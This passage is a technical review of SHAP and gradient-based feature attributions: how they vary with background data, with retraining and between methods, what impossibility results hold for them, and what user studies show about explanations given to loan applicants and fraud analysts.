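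*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares each method with the full training data on Give Me Some Credit. For the decision tree, the top three differed from the one for the full data in these shares of cases:

| Background of 100 rows | Different top three |
|---|---|
| Random rows | 6% |
| Compressed | 16% |
| K-means centres | 89% |

Across the five kinds of model, the k-means figure ranged from 78% to 90%. The tree gives the cleanest comparison, because some of the neural networks' outputs changed between the full-data and 100-row runs. For the tree, compression did worse than random rows. The tree's jumps may be part of the reason, since kernel thinning matches averages of smooth functions, although Baniecki and colleagues found improvements for XGBoost.

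### The slope at nearby inputs

The slope needs no background or random draws, so recalculating it for applicant 187 would give the same numbers. But the slope can change sharply between two almost identical inputs. In the saturated function from an earlier section, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope is 1 at x = 0.99 and 0 at x = 1.01, while the attributions for those inputs against a baseline of 0 are 0.99 and 1.

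*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a general result of this kind. If the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs, their exact SHAP values differ by at most 2√d × L times that distance, where d is the number of features. No similar bound holds for the slope, which can't be steeper than L but can still jump from L to −L between nearly identical inputs.

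In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched for such jumps in real models. They made a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of slopes looked remarkably different. This was the worst change their search found, so an average one would alter the map less.

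Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded, however, that SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs around an input) were even less stable than the gradient-based methods. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns exact values for models without jumps. On tabular data, they mostly explained random forests, whose outputs jump. If the methods drew new random samples for each input, any resulting change in the explanation would also have counted as instability.

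A common remedy for unstable slopes is SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) recommends about 50 copies, which takes about 50 times as much computation as a single slope. SmoothGrad also reintroduces random draws, and its result describes the area around the input instead of the input itself. Stability also depends on how the network is trained. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), networks trained on deliberately disturbed images had more stable slopes when the researchers added noise to the input.

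### Retrained models

Retraining the same kind of model can also change the slope. For *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) took several datasets and trained 500 neural networks on each, varying only the random starting weights. They measured how much the five features with the largest slopes overlapped between two networks for the same person and, for comparison, between two random people in one network.

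| Dataset | Same person, two networks | Two people, one network |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.46 |

On German Credit, the two networks shared little more than one of their top five features. Their top features for the same applicant overlapped hardly more than a single network's did for two different applicants. Leaving one person out of the training data, instead of changing the starting weights, gave an overlap of 0.49.

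Black and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can give everybody the same label and still have completely different slopes almost everywhere. To build the second classifier, we start with any smooth, bounded function. Adding a constant doesn't change its slope, so we can raise it until it is positive wherever the label should be "yes" and lower it until it is negative wherever the label should be "no".

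The slopes are correct, because each one describes its own network, but a lender who retrains a model every month should expect the explanations to change. Averaging the slopes of several networks made the explanations agree more, but an average explains the group of networks instead of a single one.

Two recent studies found similar changes:

- *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) retrained models that plan delivery routes, and the stop with the largest slope-based score was the same only about half the time. For one kind of model, though, the most important group of features was the same in 95% to 99% of comparisons.
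- *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) selected features by their slopes, and selections from networks with different starting weights overlapped no more than random ones. With 13 coral samples to train on, that is not very surprising.

SHAP values change with retraining too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 models trained on the same data and explained on the same test cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

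### What to report

A SHAP explanation should come with its background rows, including how many there were and how the analyst chose them, as well as the number of coalitions and the seed. The seed lets someone else repeat the run but doesn't make it more accurate. An analyst who reports only a seed could have tried several seeds and kept the explanation they liked best.

The reader therefore also needs the spread over several runs. Five runs take five times as long, but averaging them gives a better estimate. An attribution is an average over the background rows, so the mean of five runs with 100 rows each is the attribution for all 500 rows.

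When a run covers every coalition, as it does with ten features, it can be enough to estimate the spread. The model has already produced an output for every pairing of coalition and background row, so we can calculate a separate attribution against each row without running the model again. If these attributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error with 100 random rows is about 0.05/√100 = 0.005.

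For rankings, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* suggests reporting each feature's median, its range of attributions and ranks, and how often it ranks in the top three. Features that rank in the top three in at least four of five runs form a stable core. This cut-off is only an illustration, and a statistical test is stricter. With an error rate of 5%, the procedure in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs tested. Applicant 187 has no stable core, so the lender should show all six features with their ranges and not name a main reason.

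## A rejected applicant who asks what to change

An applicant who knows the reasons for a refusal will probably ask next what to change. An attribution doesn't answer that question, and its sign can even point the wrong way, as Hentschel's example function shows:

f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 − 1)² + x_2

Suppose the output is a risk score and a strict lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.1. Both features have a standard normal distribution in the background, and the average score over that background is 2. An applicant at (1.5, 0) scores 0.25, so the lender refuses them.

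| Measure | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | −1.75 | 0 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 |

The attribution of x_1 is −1.75, which is its term, 0.25, minus that term's average, 2. The negative sign is correct because this applicant's x_1 is closer to 1 than that of three quarters of the population, which keeps the score below average. But an applicant could easily read it as "x_1 lowers my risk, so more of it would help". Raising x_1 to 2 would increase the score to 1, while lowering it to 1.2 would reduce the score to 0.04 and secure the loan. Lowering x_2 by 0.2 would also be enough, although its attribution is 0.

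For inputs drawn from this distribution, the attribution and slope of x_1 have opposite signs 49% of the time. This also happens in a linear model whenever the feature is below its mean, but there we can recover the slope by dividing the attribution by the feature's signed distance from its mean. Here, that division gives −1.75/1.5 = −1.17 instead of the slope of 1, and it gives the wrong sign for 31% of inputs.

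### Why the attribution can't settle the question

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this problem. Someone sees only a prediction's attributions and has to decide which of two descriptions of the model is true for changes of up to δ from a feature's present value, such as "the output rises with this feature" or "the output falls".

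Any rule for deciding has two success rates, one for each description. Each rate is the lowest over all the models that fit that description. Always answering "rises" gives rates of 1 and 0, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, so guessing gives a total of 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the attributions can achieve a total above 1, under these conditions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP values satisfy both. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional values but leave the proof to future work.
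- The feature is continuous, or at least has more than a few possible values, and part of the background lies more than δ away from the input. A single training case at that distance is enough.
- The model could be any function that fits the description near the input and consists of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of a reasonable size can represent all of these.

The proof exploits completeness, which ties the attribution to the average background prediction. That average depends on outputs far from the input, and we can alter those without touching the model's behaviour nearby. Take a model with one feature, an input of 0, δ = 1, and a background in which 0 and 3 are equally likely. Each of these models continues in a straight line from 1 to its output at 3:

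| Model | Output between −1 and 1 | Output at 3 | Attribution | Slope at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −x | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | x | 4 | −2 | 1 |

Each model outputs 0 at the input, so its attribution is minus half its output at 3. Models A and B have the same attribution, but raising the feature has opposite effects on their outputs. Models A and C are identical near the input, but their attributions have opposite signs. Because attribution is linear, the argument extends to models with more features, which we can build by adding up one such function per feature.

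The theorem implies that an attribution can't rule out either answer unless we know something more about the model, for example that it is linear. It doesn't imply that SHAP values are wrong, or that they mislead people half the time about the models they actually use. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. SHAP does satisfy both requirements in the theorem, and this makes it unreliable for local questions.

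The slope doesn't satisfy completeness, so it escapes the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly identifies whether the output is sensitive to a small enough step. (How small depends on the model. Their statement fixes the step before the model, but for any fixed step there is a model that is flat at the input and starts to rise halfway through it.)

For simple models of the form ax^n − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution and slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in between a quarter and a half of cases. This result requires the background average of x^n to be between 0.5 and 1. The proof also requires the background average of x to be 0, which the statement of the result omits.

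People do read attributions in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. A value close to zero can also come from large effects that cancel, as with the hour of the day in the bicycle model. (The theorem itself doesn't strictly cover this case if each rule is simply applied or not, because it requires features with more than a few values.)

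### Tests on trained networks

Real networks might be better behaved than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were sets of images. They chose 20 test inputs from each dataset and moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range, which showed how the output really behaved. Then they checked whether each explanation method could answer two questions:

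- Is the output higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
- Does the output react to the feature more strongly than in 80% of comparable cases?

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On the tables, the slope, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

The first question is an unfair test of SHAP. The researchers treated a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model, this fails for every feature whose value is below its mean, so SHAP would have done badly even on models where we can calculate the right answer from the SHAP values. A fairer test would have divided each attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its mean. The same problem may explain why integrated gradients did better with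 each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean. No value is below the minimum, so the difference is never negative.

This objection doesn't apply to the second question, which uses only the absolute size of the attribution. SHAP's poor results on that question are better evidence that attributions are a weak guide to local behaviour.

### The slope as advice, and running the model again

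The slope also has limits as advice, because applicants rarely make tiny changes. For the applicant at (1.5, 0), it gives these estimates:

| Change in x_1 | Change in score, by the slope | Actual change in score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | +2 |

The slope gives the right direction for a small step, but an applicant who went too far would end up with a higher score than before. A slope of zero can be just as misleading, because in a saturated network or a decision tree, a larger change might still reverse the decision.

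A yes/no feature can't change by a small amount. A neural network still has a slope for it, because the network treats 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers. If home ownership enters the score as x², the slope for someone who doesn't own a home is 0, but buying one would raise the score by 1. For a homeowner the slope is 2, but selling would lower the score by only 1.

An applicant can't act on the slope for a feature like age, even if it is accurate. Other features change together. Taking out a loan to pay off a credit card, for example, alters several at once, but each slope measures the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. Watson adds that the nearest accepted input isn't necessarily the easiest to reach. How hard a change is depends on the person, and some useful actions may not correspond to any feature of the model.

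Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. This deals with large steps, yes/no features and flat regions, though somebody still has to decide which changes are realistic. They also calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a feature has any effect nearby. Suppose the output can change by at most L times the change in the feature, and we want to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen values of the feature, the probability of detecting it is

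1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

For L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five runs have a 92% chance. If ten features can change together, each run's chance falls to 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000, and the search takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is still far fewer than the 102,400 runs per borrower that KernelSHAP needed in the credit example, although those runs served a different purpose.

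### When the baseline is one small step away

The two measures do agree in one situation, which is when the baseline is very close to the input. Let the baseline be x − h, where h_i is the step in feature i. When feature i joins a coalition, it moves by h_i while each of the other features stays at its baseline or its present value. The output changes by h_i times the slope somewhere along that move. All these points lie in the small box between the baseline and the input, so if the slopes are continuous, they are all close to the slope at the input. The feature therefore adds nearly the same amount to every coalition, and the average is nearly that amount too:

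φ_i ≈ h_i × ∂f/∂x_i

The same holds for integrated gradients, which average the slope along a line through the same box. Here are the attributions of x_1 for the applicant at 1.5, with baselines that come closer and closer:

| Baseline | Attribution | Attribution divided by step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1.49 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The last column approaches the slope of 1. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which applies only when part of the background lies outside the region the question is about.

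A group of nearby references is less useful if it surrounds the input. With references at 1.4 and 1.6, the single-baseline attributions are 0.09 and −0.11, and their average of −0.01 gives almost no information about the slope. The references have to lie in the direction the applicant might move.

### Accepted neighbours as the background

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, choose references that the applicant might want to resemble. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, works in three steps:

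1. It finds the 100 training inputs that are closest to the applicant and get the opposite decision. The distance is the sum of the differences in percentile rank over all features.
2. It computes ordinary marginal SHAP values with these inputs as the background.
3. For each feature, it compares the applicant's value with the average of the neighbours and adds an arrow up or down.

The third step is necessary because, as Albini and colleagues point out, two applicants can have almost the same attributions even though one has to raise a feature and the other has to lower it.

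Suppose that our applicant at (1.5, 0) has just two accepted neighbours, at (1.2, 0) and (1.4, −0.1), with scores of 0.04 and 0.06. The attribution of x_1 is 0.21 against the first and 0.09 against the second, so the average is 0.15. For x_2 the average is 0.05. Both arrows point down, which is the right advice. Against the whole population, the attributions were −1.75 and 0. (The arrows are less helpful if some neighbours are above the applicant's value and others are below it, because the average then hides that there are two ways to succeed.)

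To test the method, Albini and colleagues simulated applicants who follow the explanation. Each applicant changes only the most important features that count against them, and only in the direction of the arrows. The number of features is limited because lenders often disclose only the main reasons for a refusal. In one version, applicants change the features in proportion to the attributions, and in another, in random proportions. They continue until the decision reverses, and the total shift in percentile ranks measures how much they had to change.

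The researchers trained XGBoost models on two sets of loan data and one of wine ratings, and used up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. They compared Counterfactual SHAP with SHAP values against three other backgrounds: the whole training set, the cases labelled with the opposite outcome, and the cases where the model predicted the opposite outcome. Counterfactual SHAP more often led to the easier route on all three datasets, and its advantage tended to grow with the number of features applicants could change. The best number of neighbours ranged from 10 to 100 across the datasets.

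Part of this advantage may come from the arrows. The other backgrounds had no arrows of their own, so the researchers gave every applicant the same ones, based on each feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. Counterfactual SHAP had arrows for each individual. Giving all the methods the same arrows would have shown how much the background contributed. The applicants were also simulated, so the tests can't show whether real people would understand the advice or could follow it.

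### How often the rankings disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared the slope, KernelSHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The comparison used German Credit, news articles, photographs and COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features. The COMPAS models predicted whether a commercial program would rate a defendant as likely to reoffend.

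For the news articles, the rank correlation between KernelSHAP and the other methods, including the slope, was only about 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. KernelSHAP used 500 coalitions for articles averaging about 44 words, so sampling error may have lowered the agreement, although the researchers found that more coalitions hardly changed the attributions.

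The disagreement on COMPAS can't come from sampling, because KernelSHAP covered all 128 coalitions. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, so for those defendants a feature near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features.

On COMPAS, the slope and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. Gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply by the feature's distance from a baseline, and the other two don't. The methods calculate different quantities, so they would disagree even if each calculation were perfect. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead different methods to produce different false explanations,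 but that can't be the whole reason, because the same split appeared for logistic regression, which is linear apart from a final conversion to a probability.

Many practitioners don't choose between methods on that basis. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 said they often encountered such disagreements. In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and could pick one or answer "it depends". They picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the two, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Common reasons were that a method had a better or newer paper behind it, or that its result matched their intuition. One participant said the choice depends on whether you want a comparison with some baseline person or the model's immediate local behaviour, which seems to be the best answer.

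*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a network's training objective. This can make the rankings more alike, but it changes the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves impossibility results for the slope as well, and many of them carry over to any explanation derived from it.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models instead of methods. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs of models with equivalent predictions differed in their top three features, and 8.0% shared none of them. When one model was linear and the other used trees, the top three differed in 87.6% of pairs. Two lenders can therefore refuse the same applicant for different stated reasons, and a change that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

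## Fraud analysts shown eight versions of the explanation

Explanations also go to the people who check a model's decisions. A fraud analyst, for example, sees a card payment, the model's risk score and the features behind it, and decides whether the payment is fraudulent. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026), Inês Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether it matters to such reviewers how SHAP fills in the absent features. They compared eight versions:

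| Version | Source of the absent values |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero for every feature |
| Mean baseline | Each feature's mean |
| Uniform | Random values spread evenly over each feature's range |
| Marginal | Random rows of the data |
| Independent | The data, with each feature drawn separately |
| Conditional | Mostly rows that resemble the case on the known features |
| Counterfactual | Altered copies of the case that get a different output |
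| Filtered | Rows whose predictions fall in a chosen range |

The marginal version takes all the absent values from the same row, so they are still consistent with each other. The independent version (which the paper calls "joint-marginal") can take each one from a different row.

### One design of explainer for all eight

Each version normally comes with its own software, and the programs differ in their shortcuts and sampling errors. Participants might have reacted to those differences instead of to the backgrounds, so the researchers trained an explainer network like FastSHAP's for each version. The networks had the same design and training method and differed only in their rule for absent features.

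They checked the trained explainer networks against KernelSHAP with a large number of coalitions. For six of the versions, the explainer picked the same top feature as KernelSHAP 80% to 90% of the time, but agreement fell to 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. The researchers consider the explainers accurate enough to rule out approximation errors as a cause of their results. The counterfactual explainer seems too inaccurate for that, since it put the wrong feature first in almost half of the cases.

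### The trial

The cases came from five datasets: health risks in pregnancy (6 features), German Credit (20), incomes (10), home-equity loans (22) and real card payments (54). For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a set of decision trees built with LightGBM, a library similar to XGBoost.

The 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews, about 100 each. Only five were professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew a lot about machine learning and Shapley values. Each participant saw different versions in random order, without knowing which was which, and some cases had no explanation, as a control.

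The screen showed the risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short automatic comments such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the raw data. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", gave their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation clear or confusing. They couldn't return to earlier cases.

### More confidence, no better decisions

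The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio multiplies the odds of something, which are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a probability of 50% to 60%. The table gives standard errors after the ± signs. The odds ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

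| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 |
| Uniform | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Independent | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
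| Counterfactual | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.55 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 |
| Filtered | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, and the eight odds ratios average about 0.95. But the estimates are uncertain. For the independent version, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people are right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 76% to 87% of the time with one. The study therefore can't rule out that one of the versions helps, but it gives no good reason to expect that.

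Confidence rose with the mean-baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions, and these effects remain significant after correcting for the testing of eight versions. Two of the three had the least accurate explainers, so some participants may have gained confidence from attributions that were wrong even by that version's own definition. Wrong explanations can also make people worse at predicting a model's decisions, as happened to participants who saw maps unrelated to the classifier in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study of image classifiers with 1,150 participants.

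Participants found the independent version clearest and the zero baseline most confusing. The gap between the independent and marginal versions (1.52 and 1.18) could easily be due to chance, and the two gave similar attributions. The zero baseline made the typical review about 16% longer, and no version made it noticeably shorter.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. An analyst who is more confident but no more accurate might well skip a second check. But the results don't show that explanations led people to repeat the model's mistakes. Testing that would require comparing how often people agreed with the model when it was wrong, with and without an explanation. Participants made far more errors when the model's score was further from the truth (an odds ratio of 0.19 for accuracy), but that figure covers all the reviews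 together, so the explanations may not have contributed to those errors.

Earlier tests of SHAP are consistent with the accuracy result. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) concluded from two experiments that SHAP explanations alone may not be very useful for checking alerts, although they affected how people reasoned. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), 89 people predicted a text model's outputs before and after seeing SHAP explanations. Their accuracy was 72.4% before and 71.9% after.

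### Why the automatic scores didn't predict clarity

Researchers often judge explanations by automatic scores because trials with people are slow and expensive. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated several such scores and checked whether they predicted the participants' ratings. None of the usual scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence.

One of the scores comes from a deletion test, which resembles Erion and colleagues' removal tests but measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The zero baseline did best on this test and worst on clarity. The test depends only on the model and the order of the features, so it can't measure whether the comparison makes sense to a person. If the test replaces removed features with zeros, it also favours the zero baseline, which does the same.

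A linear model shows why a zero baseline might confuse people. Suppose that each year of age adds 0.05 to the risk score, the average age is 40 and the customer is 41. Age's attribution is 0.05 against the mean but 2.05 against zero. With the zero baseline, the analyst would see age near the top of the chart for almost every customer, including this one, whose age is ordinary.

Another score measures sparsity, which is how concentrated the attributions are on a few features. Many researchers assume that sparse explanations are easier to understand. The filtered version was the sparsest, but participants rated it confusing more often than average. The conditional version was the least sparse and did better than average.

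The screen's design may explain part of this. The score covers all the features, but participants saw only the top four. With the card payments, 50 of the 54 attributions were hidden, so spreading credit among them couldn't make the chart harder to read. If one feature had nearly all the credit, the other three bars would be almost empty and the analyst would learn little from them.

The researchers also report that sparsity was negatively associated with confidence, and they take this as evidence against the usual assumption. But their score is the sum of the absolute attributions divided by the square root of the sum of the squared attributions, which is lower for sparser explanations. Unless they reversed the score before the analysis, the result means that sparser explanations made people more confident. The averages roughly fit the researchers' reading, since the conditional version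 raised confidence the most.

People's ratings of explanations are also an imperfect guide. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses on text and tables, and one of the best-rated kinds of explanation did not clearly help people predict the model's behavior.

### How far the results reach

The study covers only tabular data, and explanations of images or text may work differently. It took place in a controlled setting, so it can't show how analysts' habits change after months of use. The analysis combines results from professionals and other participants, and from fraud and pregnancy risks, so we can't tell which version a professional fraud analyst would find clearest.

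Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. That is a reason for some caution, although this result is unlikely to help the company promote its explanations. The researchers have published the measurements from the reviews but not the card payments.

### Comparing SHAP with gradients

None of the eight versions used the slope, so the study doesn't show whether SHAP or gradients work better for users. A slope version would have been easy to add for the logistic regression, but with LightGBM nearly all the slopes would have been zero. Two earlier experiments, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), have the same problem. Each used TreeSHAP on a tree model and had only three professional fraud analysts.

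There seems to be no good study comparing the plain slope with SHAP on a task where the explanation ought to help. The closest one uses integrated gradients instead of the plain slope. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) showed 139 people photographs with the correct label and a map of the important regions. The participants had to judge whether the network's prediction was right without seeing it. The network was right in exactly half of the cases, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

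| Method | Correct judgements | When the network was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.644 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.603 | 0.784 | 0.421 |
| SHAP | 0.558 | 0.335 | 0.781 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.532 | 0.561 | 0.504 |

Grad-CAM uses slopes inside the network to mark broad regions of the image. Confidence scores are the network's numbers for its top three classes, without a map or the names of the classes in the prediction task. The scores did significantly better than every map. Labarta and colleagues found little or no practical difference between the maps.

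The researchers conclude that SHAP was best at helping people question the network. But with SHAP, participants thought the network was wrong about 72% of the time, when it was actually wrong half the time. They seem to have caught more of its mistakes mainly because they distrusted most of its answers. Each participant also judged only four images per method.

Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, did test the plain slope, along with GradientSHAP. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated how well the maps justified a network's mistakes, giving the slope 3.26 and GradientSHAP 3.38. For consistency between images of the same bird species, the ratings were 3.79 and 3.90. Each survey received only 20 to 25 responses, and these gaps are much smaller than the spread of individual ratings, which was about one point. GradientSHAP also estimates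 expected gradients, so the comparison provides little evidence about Shapley values.

In a study in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), people judged whether a black border around an image had influenced the network. They were right 63.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 51.7% with integrated gradients, and somewhere in between with SHAP. The SHAP maps divided each image into about 100 patches, and the border ran through many of them, which made its effect hard to see. SHAP might have done better if the image had been divided differently.

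*MorphoSHAP* (2026), the latest comparison, had 43 participants guess the object in a partly masked image. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 81.6% with PartitionSHAP, an existing SHAP method for images, and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, the paper's own method. Yet they chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials. Like the masks in the X-ray tests, this task can't be used to tell whether the network relied on something else in the image.

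For text, *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) compared the plain slope and integrated gradients with no explanation, and both significantly improved people's predictions of the model's output. SHAP brought no such improvement in the text study with 89 people, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't show that gradients help more than SHAP.
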